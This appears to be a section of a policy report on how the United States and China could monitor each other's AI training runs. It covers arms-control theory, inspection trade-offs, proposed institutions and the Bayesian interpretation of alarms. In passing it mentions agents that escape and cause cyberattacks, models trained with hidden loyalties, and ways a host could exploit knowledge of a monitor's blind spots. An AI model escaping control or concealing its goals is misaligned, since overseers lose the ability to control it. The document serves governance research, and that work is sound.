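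The two papers are compatible, and neither supports the claim that states can reliably check a rival's training runs today. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, gives a similar assessment in a forum post, *Recent work on AI workload verification*. In David's view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and the new tools would later allow the data centres to restart.

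Monitoring without a cap can begin with weaker evidence, because a missed violation does less harm when neither side has given up its own development. For the Texas notice, the two governments could start with interviews, a whistleblower programme and power meters that both have examined. Together these might reveal a crude deception, such as a site declared idle while drawing full power, but they would probably miss a small and well-organised one.

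The more ambitious devices need a trial in both countries. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment is a precedent, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. An AI version could use one rack in each country, running a model whose weights are already public, so neither side would risk a valuable secret. Each government could then try to deceive the other's equipment, and both would find out how often an accurate record fails the check.

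## Limiting what monitoring reveals

A trial with a public model puts no secrets at risk, but a working training site holds many. If a Chinese inspector came to check the Texas notice, American officials would have to decide how much to show. The inspector would need enough access to confirm the notice, but if officials showed too much, China might learn so much about American methods that the harm to the United States would outweigh the benefit of reassuring China.

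### Why states refuse inspections that could help them

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why they so seldom agree to spend less. The usual answer is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman found this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look. Their own explanation runs as follows:

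1. Arming is expensive, and so is a war to stop it, so rivals can gain from a deal to limit weapons.
2. A state keeps to the deal only if its rival would probably catch it cheating.
3. If spies and satellites cannot catch cheating reliably, the state has to let inspectors in.
4. Inspectors also see things they did not come for, which may help their government attack the host or out-arm it.
5. The inspecting government cannot bind itself to ignore what it learns, so the host limits access to what it considers safe.
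6. A deal is therefore possible only if catching cheats takes no more access than the host can safely allow.

In their model, the second step sets a minimum chance of detection, τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, S is the benefit of the deal that the cheat would lose, G is its gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying.

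Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If λ is 10 per cent, the monitor needs about a 22 per cent chance of detecting an attempt to cheat. If cheats can work faster and λ is 20 per cent, it needs a 62.5 per cent chance. If the host can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance, a deal is possible in the first case but not the second, even if both states want one. If inspections revealed nothing except attempts to cheat, the host could allow any amount of access, and a deal would be possible however tempting cheating was.

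Monitoring without a cap can rely on weaker evidence, but its inspections are no less likely to expose the host's secrets, because inspectors walk past the same machines either way.

### Evidence from Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes, but that office also ran his personal security. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials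 took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted the inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Iraq also had reason to doubt that Washington would ever lift its sanctions. It might have seen little reward for accepting inspections even if they had been safe.

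Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared inspectors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried about its enemies learning this, and also about its ally France, which might have stopped believing that Britain could defend it against Germany.

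The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles are the best test of whether limiting what inspections reveal helps states reach agreement, because the two states and the weapons stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there. The treaty followed in 1987. But Soviet policy was also changing, and the Politburo had concluded that its generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets. Better inspection procedures were probably necessary for the treaty, but they may not have been enough.

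Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the details of inspection matter. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why states that want an agreement fail to reach one, so it is less useful when a state does not want one.

### Where AI data centres fall

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two scales, with 29 cases because some technologies changed over time. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely a monitor must look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else the monitor would see.

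| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections where needed | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

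A civilian enrichment plant can make fuel for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. States allow this because the inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. Satellites were once similarly separate from other military technology, but after 1970 armed forces and businesses came to use them widely. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

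Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. That forecast extrapolates beyond their data set, which leaves out components, means of production and technologies that only enhance other weapons. These exclusions seem to cover chips and data centres.

By their criteria, AI data centres score low on distinguishability. A large one is easy to tell from a warehouse, but military and civilian models need the same chips and similar training. An operator can switch from one to the other by loading different software, which is faster than converting most other buildings to military use. It is easier to detect a large training run than to determine its purpose, but outside observers can't reliably do either.

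Data centres are highly integrated, since one cluster may serve paying customers, company researchers and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking a training run might therefore see traces of all three groups' work. Daley places frontier computing between missile silos and biotechnology because it needs large, visible installations but mixes many kinds of work. That seems right for the largest sites, but smaller shared ones are closer to biotechnology.

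A site's position on the second scale is partly a choice. The two governments could require companies to carry out declared runs in buildings with no government work or customer data, so that inspections would reveal less. The history of missiles suggests that such changes can help. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of missile talks in the early 1970s, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the missiles' move into silos, which did not look like civilian launch pads. Separate buildings would leave some chips idle between runs, and companies would want compensation for that.

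### What a monitor could learn, and who would use it

| What could leak | How a monitor might learn it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training methods** | Network traffic, workload records, interviews | Rival developers, at home and abroad |
| **Reserve capacity** | Chip inventories, the time it takes to assemble a large run | Military planners estimating how fast a state could expand |
| **Bottlenecks** | Outages, spare parts, links between chips | Export control officials and saboteurs |
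| **Military work** | Which sites or racks are closed to inspectors | Intelligence services and those who choose targets |
| **User data** | Records of requests to a model | Foreign spies, and the users' own government |

The United States and China face different risks from monitoring. American developers are ahead, so they would lose more if their training methods leaked. China's government is more secretive, so outsiders could learn more from even a routine visit. Coe and Vaynman similarly compare a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites to one where the military runs the sites and the government controls the news. Both sides may therefore see equal numbers of inspections as unfair.

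Combining records makes the problem worse. Daley warns that a monitor could match reports of chip use with satellite images, hiring and publications to work out when a new model is due. It could also keep the data and analyse them again years later with better AI, so a host has to consider what its records might reveal in the future.

### How caution leads to demands for more access

Suppose American officials fear that China could work out a company's methods from detailed records of chip use, so they supply only monthly totals. The totals leave Chinese analysts unsure whether a large run took place. Opponents of the arrangement in Beijing cite this doubt to demand daily records or a site visit. The demand looks to the Americans like an attempt to spy, so they become more cautious. Daley calls this a feedback loop and thinks that better monitoring technology could speed it up. If AI can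 extract more evidence of cheating from the monthly totals, it can probably extract more secrets too, so the Americans may supply even less.

Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

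The missile negotiations show that the loop can also work in reverse. The United States reduced its demands once it considered what Soviet inspectors would see under the same rules. A state that must grant whatever access it requests has a reason to request less. This restraint is weaker when the two states have different things to hide. China, for example, might readily offer access to its less advanced training methods in exchange for access to American ones. Daley does not estimate how strong the loop would be for AI, and the loop remains a plausible prediction.

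### Testing filterability

Daley's proposed remedy is *filterability*. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to an agreed question from everything else it could reveal, and the monitored party should be able to confirm what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. The missile sensor met the first requirement. *Managed access*, an inspection under agreed limits on what inspectors may see, take and keep, is not enough on its own because inspectors remember what they saw.

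The taps and reruns that Cankaya proposes are a useful test case because the raw data never leave the owner's building:

- **Collected.** The owner can check that only hashes go to the monitor. But the number and timing of the hashes could show how busy the cluster is, unless the tap sends them at a constant rate.
- **Kept.** Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. The design mostly avoids this problem by keeping the data in a sealed facility on the site, though the monitor can store the hashes and answers forever.
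- **Disclosed.** A yes or no about one record reveals very little. Thousands of answers could reveal more, especially if the monitor chose the records to learn about something else, so a random draw that both sides can check would be safer.

Filterability also makes it easier for a host to hide work from the monitor, because a host that knows exactly what the monitor collects also knows what it misses. Random checks of the committed records reduce this risk.

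Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could do the same against a hostile state. No filter can stop an intelligence service from combining the permitted answers with information from elsewhere. Daley therefore expects filterability to slow the loop but not stop it. Slowing it is a reasonable aim for a narrow question, such as how much compute a declared run used. Answers about whether a model is safe would be much harder to filter, because the people asking may not know in advance which details matter.

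### Making frontier research public

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes almost the opposite approach. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the organisation wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

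The plan centres on an agreement between the United States and China to put nearly all AI chips in licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could check the other's work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo names "total research transparency" as the plan's second principle, after buying time. Anyone could see almost everything a company's researchers see, including code and training results, and could pay to run the same experiments. Model weights, customer data and a few other sensitive items would stay secret.

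If training methods are public, a foreign inspector cannot steal them, so the plan eliminates one of the possible leaks listed in the table. Inspectors could still leak information about reserve capacity, bottlenecks and military work.

The main reason given for openness is that it would improve decisions about safety. Officials who want to know whether a new training method is dangerous now depend heavily on the companies that profit from it, whereas under the plan any competent outsider could check. A METR employee who has assessed AI companies supports this argument on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The employee writes that METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the employee compared the work to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether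 anyone knew of an unlocked door. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the companies' answers, and once more people could see them, they raised new considerations.

Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model with hidden loyalties. And companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their rivals would get them immediately.

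### Objections to open research

Critics in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread fear that publishing algorithms would help people outside the view of data centre inspectors. An efficient enough method might run on modest hardware, or make existing downloadable models much more dangerous. Another participant added that nobody can take back a published method if openness turns out to be a mistake.

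The authors accept that algorithms would spread but doubt that secrecy would prevent this. They guess, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness. About 47 per cent would leak if researchers worked inside a secure boundary that only redacted reports, finished models and the researchers themselves could leave. The figure falls to 14 per cent only if the researchers can neither leave nor communicate with the outside. Full openness therefore leaks about 20 percentage points more than the middle option. The authors also want regulators to slow the search for new algorithms, and they see weaker commercial incentives for that research as an advantage. But one author conceded on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation, which weakens the claim that openness would end the race by itself.

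Theft of the weights is a separate danger. The plan would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief could extract an 810-gigabyte model in a little over nine days. Astral Codex Ten says that extracting the weights over the network would take decades, but it would take that long (about 26 years) only if the thief could use no more than a thousandth of the allowance. The protection therefore depends on someone noticing the theft, which the plan tries to ensure by publishing a copy of everything that leaves the site.

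The political obstacles are more serious. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington is most likely to refuse the terms most attractive to China, which are access to algorithms and time to catch up. Each side would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence, and much of the necessary equipment does not exist. Friedman reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. The METR employee likes the idea but agrees that it would mean forcing powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

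The reply is that the scenario shows what governments should do, and that China has reason to agree because it is behind. This answers only half of the objection, because the scenario assumes that the United States makes good choices even though it would be giving up a lead.

Critics also worry that the plan could concentrate power. Equipment that lets governments check how data centres are used could let them read what citizens ask AI systems, and a government could keep the equipment after dropping the privacy rules. Friedman adds that AI could strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's control at home even if no country dominated abroad. The plan's proponents reply that power would be more concentrated under most alternatives, and that their plan would put advanced AI in the hands of more companies in more countries and let the public see how developers train it. They also say the plan would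 still work if much more AI use went unrecorded. Recording less would help protect privacy, but a government could later reverse that change.

For a first arrangement between the United States and China, disclosing only the minimum needed for each claim is safer, because the two governments can widen access later but can't undo the disclosure of a method. The METR employee's experience is still a good argument for more openness about safety. Both countries could let outside researchers ask open-ended questions about how developers test their models and what went wrong, while keeping the training code private.

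## Deciding who runs the monitoring and who sees the results

Washington could send its notice about the training run in Texas directly to Beijing, or both governments could file their notices with a joint office, an international agency or a private body. Both governments will care a great deal about who receives the notices, because the recipient will learn where the chips are and decide which discrepancies to pursue.

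### Five possible monitors

| Monitor | Access | Speed | Expertise | Neutrality | If the US or China stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each state watches the other** | Satellites and spies, plus any agreed visits | Fast | High in the two leading states, low in most others | None | Outside surveillance continues |
| **Joint US–China office** | Whatever both governments grant | Fast for notices, slow in disputes | On loan from both governments | Balanced between the two, not towards others | There is no office |
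| **Network of national AI institutes** | Models that companies agree to share | Fairly fast for tests | Strong on models, weak on chips and buildings | Each institute answers to its own government | It covers only willing states |
| **International agency** | Legal rights in member states | Slow to set up and to change | Must compete with AI companies for engineers | Potentially the best | It has no rights there |
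| **Independent private body** | Public evidence and invitations | Fast | Good, but few people | Free of governments, less so of funders and companies | Outside research continues |

Nuclear rivals have mostly monitored each other directly. Under New START, American and Russian officers inspected each other's bases, because the treaty had no inspectorate of its own. A government can act on such reports without doubting whom the inspectors work for, since it sent them itself. But its rival has no reason to believe the reports, and other states learn only what one of the two governments chooses to share.

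A joint office would give both sides the same record. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had a forum of this kind, the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations met in private to discuss compliance with their missile treaties. It settled many technical complaints but not the dispute over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983 and Moscow did not admit was a violation until 1989. A joint office can clear up misunderstandings, but it will struggle to establish that either side has cheated if each can block a finding.

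The network of AI institutes has the most experience of testing models. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, founded it in November 2024. China was not among them. Shortly afterwards, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. But the institutes do not count chips, and a company that gives a friendly government's testers access to a model can refuse access to testers from a rival government.

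Private bodies can begin without a treaty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names, did so and has worked well, though governments often complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. Epoch AI needed nobody's approval to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, but it has no right to go inside.

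For the United States and China, a joint office backed by each side's own surveillance looks like the best start. An agency would take years to set up, and neither government would show a private body anything classified. The office would be weak at proving deliberate deception, but each side could keep using its own intelligence for that.

### Lessons from four international agencies

People who propose an AI agency usually have one of four existing bodies in mind. The sizes below are approximate.

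| | What it checks | Size | Right to inspect | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** | Whether states divert nuclear material to weapons | 2,500 staff; regular budget of just over €400 million, over a third of it for inspections | Routine visits to declared sites, with wider access in states that accept it | Member states; a yearly summary is public |
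| **Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)** | Destruction of chemical weapons, and the chemical industry | 500 staff; €80 million | Routine visits, and "challenge" inspections anywhere at a member's request | Members; some investigations are public |
| **International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)** | Whether governments supervise aviation properly | Several hundred staff; somewhat over C$100 million | Audits of national authorities | Mostly public |
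| **Financial Action Task Force (FATF)** | Laws against money laundering, and how well they work | A few dozen staff | Officials from other countries visit by arrangement | Public |

The IAEA, the most popular model, is a poor guide to how the United States and China could monitor each other. Its compulsory inspections cover states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow never relied on it to count each other's missiles. Trager and colleagues add that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas their interests in regulating AI diverge. A similar agency for AI might work well for Malaysia or the Netherlands but leave the United States and China uninspected.

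The IAEA's handling of secrets is more useful. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's clandestine sites, the agency began to use intelligence from member states. To protect it, the agency had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few see the material, and made leaks punishable. Governments could also brief the director general in private. Research cited by Trager and colleagues suggests that states shared more as a result. The agency also kept its own ability to judge whether the material was true, which matters because a state might supply false intelligence to provoke an intrusive inspection of a rival.

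Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand that the OPCW carry out a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the organisation's council can stop it only with a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. A request is a public accusation, which may turn out to be wrong, expose an intelligence source or provoke a request in return. By contrast, the United States and Russia used nearly all their routine inspections under New START, which did not involve accusing the other side. An AI arrangement should therefore give each side a yearly quota of visits that need no stated suspicion.

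ICAO and FATF examine governments rather than airlines or banks, which keeps them small. ICAO also helps states fix the problems it finds. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO's staff to train local officials. ICAO kept its audit results confidential for several years before its members agreed to publish them. A new AI monitor could likewise widen access to its findings once governments have seen how it treats them.

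FATF's influence comes from its published lists of countries with weak controls, which make banks elsewhere wary of doing business there. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside FATF adopt its standards because they think doing so serves their interests. But such pressure works less well on large states. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but through 2025 it did not put Russia on either of its lists, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. A list of countries with poor AI oversight would worry the United States or China far less than a small state that needs foreign chips.

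None of these bodies is fully independent of its members. The United States, for example, pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. A monitor that depended on two rivals for its money would be even easier to weaken by withholding funds. Having them pay several years in advance would help.

### Three designs for a new institution

Ho and colleagues propose four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, a Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would conduct research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would do any monitoring. It would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. It might only collect states' own reports, or it might inspect data centres. The paper does not settle who would receive the findings.

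A small group of states with frontier AI could make decisions faster than a larger one, but might find it harder to recruit other states later. To attract them, the group could offer members access to AI systems or computing power. That would give most countries a reason to join, but not the two that already have the most of both.

Trager and colleagues would have an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions. National regulators would do most of the work by licensing three things:

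- models trained with more than about 10^24 operations
- companies that train models above a certain size
- data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips, whose operators would account for their chips and report customers that train frontier models

The organisation would examine whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports that involved AI from uncertified ones, and might also deny them chips. Detailed information about a company would stay with its own government. Other states would mainly learn whether the country had passed.

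This protects trade secrets, and it would also suit states that cannot afford a regulator, because the organisation could monitor their companies for them. It would do much less for a state that distrusts a rival government, since an American official who suspects Beijing of concealing a training run would gain little from a certificate that relies on Beijing's own supervision. The plan also excludes military AI. Former IAEA head Hans Blix once compared the agency's work to inspecting lifts, and said that a sign saying the owner had done the inspection might be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote this to support monitoring companies directly, but they expect the states with the most advanced companies to supervise their own.

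*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the central role to two rivals, the United States and China. They would initially be the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that collected declarations and coordinated inspections. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would begin to require a licence.

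Every member state would register each cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where possible, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. States would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the technical body would receive the estimated compute and supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

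Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would give the US and Chinese governments all the information it received or produced, and could not "filter or withhold" any of it. Other governments might get summaries of model tests. The public would get details only if the head of the technical body thought publishing them might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Giving both rivals everything makes sense if, as the draft assumes, each will insist on doing its own analysis. But it conflicts with the draft's promise to protect the identity of whistleblowers. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden cluster, the technical body would have to pass the report to the Chinese government, which might work out who wrote it even without a name. The rule on unfiltered sharing needs an exception for such reports.

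The MIRI draft's other problem is that challenge inspections require the Executive Council's consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States could block one of an American site. The draft models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention the accused state does not take part in the vote. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent access to declared sites and each side's own intelligence, and a veto would look suspicious. It would still be safer to let each side choose a fixed number of sites to inspect each year, which the other could not refuse.

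### Raw data or conclusions

A monitor that shares only its conclusions gives away fewer secrets. It might report that a site in Texas did no large undeclared training in March, without releasing the records behind that finding. Readers then have to trust the monitor, which rivals will be reluctant to do on a question that affects their security. Trager and colleagues see a similar weakness in safety standards that a state recommends without disclosing its technical reasons, because other states would be less likely to act on them.

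What each side should see depends on the information. Chip counts and start dates reveal little about training methods, so each side can share them and let the other do its own analysis. For records of the computation itself, sharing only a conclusion is safer. If taps and reruns become reliable, neither side would have to trust a third party for that conclusion.

The parties should also agree in advance which conclusions the monitor may draw. For several years the OPCW's own investigators could report that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but had no mandate to say who. Members gave the organisation that power in 2018, over Russia's objections. An AI monitor could likewise find that an agent had broken into a foreign network, but lack the authority to name the agent's developer.

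### Who should have access

The United States and China should have equal access to each other's declarations, because evidence that only one rival sees does less to reduce mistrust. The case for giving every government the same access is weaker, because each additional government that holds a file makes a leak more likely. If each government had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a given file in a year, the chance of a leak would be about 2 per cent if two governments held it and about 86 per cent if all 193 members of the United Nations did. These figures are illustrative, and real leaks are not independent, but they show why a detailed register cannot circulate as widely as a summary.

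A register of data centres can also be used as a list of targets. The MIRI draft treats this as an advantage, because a state whose chips are easy to find and strike may be less willing to break the agreement. It is more of a drawback in an arrangement meant to calm two rivals. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, and Iranian officials complained that an agency report had given the attackers a pretext. The largest AI data centres are already visible in satellite images, so declaring them adds little danger, but declaring smaller or military sites adds more.

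Publishing monitoring results makes it harder for a government to hide an embarrassing finding and lets independent researchers correct mistakes, but it also makes it harder for leaders to resolve a false alarm quietly. The office could address both concerns by delaying publication, releasing yearly totals and a list of closed inquiries while keeping current inquiries private.

Most countries have no frontier developer but would still suffer from a cyberattack by an escaped agent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued in November 2026 that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Some of these countries also have bargaining power, because a chip balance requires records from Taiwan and the Netherlands, and from Malaysia and Singapore if it is to cover rented and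 smuggled chips. These governments could reasonably refuse to report to an office that told them nothing in return.

But wider membership also carries a risk. Trager and colleagues warn that states with less advanced industries may use an international body to discover technological secrets, as some are believed to have done through the IAEA. These states most need warnings, test results and help interpreting them. The following division would provide these without giving them the most sensitive material.

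| Information | US and China | Other participating states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious incidents** | At once | At once if the danger could reach them | Once disclosure no longer helps attackers |
| **Model tests and safety practices** | Full reports | Findings, and help with interpreting them | Findings that are not sensitive |
| **Chip totals by country** | Yes | Yes | Yes, yearly |
| **Sites and planned training runs** | Yes | Only for their own territory and companies | No |
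| **Records of computation** | Agreed answers only | No | No |

### What existing bodies do in late 2026

Of the international bodies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, comes closest to monitoring what AI developers do. Since February 2025 it has collected and published reports in which developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describe their own risk management. The reports follow a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process. But companies take part voluntarily, and the reports do not have to include chip counts or planned training runs. Other international bodies assess published science, test models or discuss rules, and the new US–China channel is meant only for incidents.

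The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts are to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The panel is close to the commission that Ho and colleagues had in mind, and they foresaw its main difficulty, a shortage of research on advanced AI. For comparison, the climate assessment they cite drew on 14,000 papers. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November 2026, Guterres said that the panel gives all countries the same evidence, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That evidence may help governments agree on what is dangerous, but the panel has no power to ask a company how many chips it is using. The related Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can speak, does not inspect anything either.

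The network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works on methods for measuring what models can do. An institute may learn a good deal about a company's precautions while testing its model, but the network has no system for passing that information to a rival state.

The Paris Call of 9 November is meant to add faster warnings when something goes wrong. Its signatories call rapid alert systems essential and commit to sharing information on serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and other warning signs. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), only recognises the value of "exploring whether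 a cooperation mechanism would help" and does not say who would receive an alert, or how soon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth.

The signatories may not all have the same text. The Dutch version lists verification among the matters on which the talks found results to be urgent, and so does the French presidency's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The word is missing from the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), perhaps because it reproduces an earlier draft. The Canadian page names six states, and the Dutch page names nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so American companies might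 share warnings with European governments even while their own government stays out. No Chinese developer signed, so the call would give the US government little information about China.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Such oversight could include reports on training runs or chips, but his suggestions don't require them.

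The proposal has wide support among states that fear being left out. At that year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States has so far preferred a lighter approach at home, and in September Donald Trump had AI executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to let independent observers examine their developers.

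## Judging the evidence and acting on it

Monitors will eventually see something that does not match a declaration, such as a data centre that draws more power than its declared use would explain. Officials then have to judge how likely the other side is to be cheating and, separately, decide what to do about it. Those who already want to act will be tempted to treat the first signal as proof of cheating.

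### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in any given quarter. The monitor's equipment raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the quarters when the state cheats and in 10 per cent of those when it doesn't. Over 1,000 quarters, the state cheats in 50, which produce 45 alarms, and is honest in 950, which produce 95. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the chance that the state is cheating from 5 per cent to about 32 per cent. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent, because only 5 of the 860 quarters without an alarm involve cheating.

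The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of an alarm if cheating / chance of an alarm if honest).

Multiplying the old odds of cheating, 1 to 19, by the ratio of 9 gives new odds of 9 to 19. If a second source with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the odds become 81 to 19, a probability of 81 per cent. If the second source raises no alarm, the odds return to 1 to 19.

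Sources are often less independent than they look. If the second analyst repeats the first one's conclusion half the time, two alarms raise the estimated chance of cheating to only 45 per cent. If the second analyst always does so, it stays at 32 per cent. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. A US commission later found that nearly all the information had come from one of them, a defector code-named Curveball, who had made it up. In AI monitoring, a satellite estimate and a power meter reading are fairly independent of each other, but two reports that both rely on the owner's meter are not.

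The starting estimate matters as much as the equipment. An official who starts at 50 per cent will be at 90 per cent after one alarm, while a colleague who starts at 5 per cent will be at 32 per cent after the same alarm. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, described the result, in which equally competent experts may largely agree on what the data show but bitterly disagree about what they mean.

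The monitor can also choose how easily its equipment raises an alarm. The error rates below are invented, and the starting chance is again 5 per cent.

| Setting | Cheating detected | False alarms | Chance of cheating after an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | 99% | 30% | 15% | 0.1% |
| **Middle** | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| **Strict** | 60% | 1% | 76% | 2.1% |

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models this choice for a state that does not know whether its partner will comply anyway, cheat anyway, or cheat only if it expects to escape detection. A sensitive setting makes most sense against a partner that monitoring can deter, and mainly produces quarrels with one that would comply anyway.

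American officials used to ask for systems that would give unambiguous evidence. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, showed that a more ambiguous system may be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. The figures above suggest one way this could happen. If good monitoring lowers a state's chance of cheating from 5 to 1 per cent, an alarm from the same equipment raises that chance to only 8 per cent. Most alarms are then false because the monitoring has deterred most of the cheating.

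### How much certainty is enough

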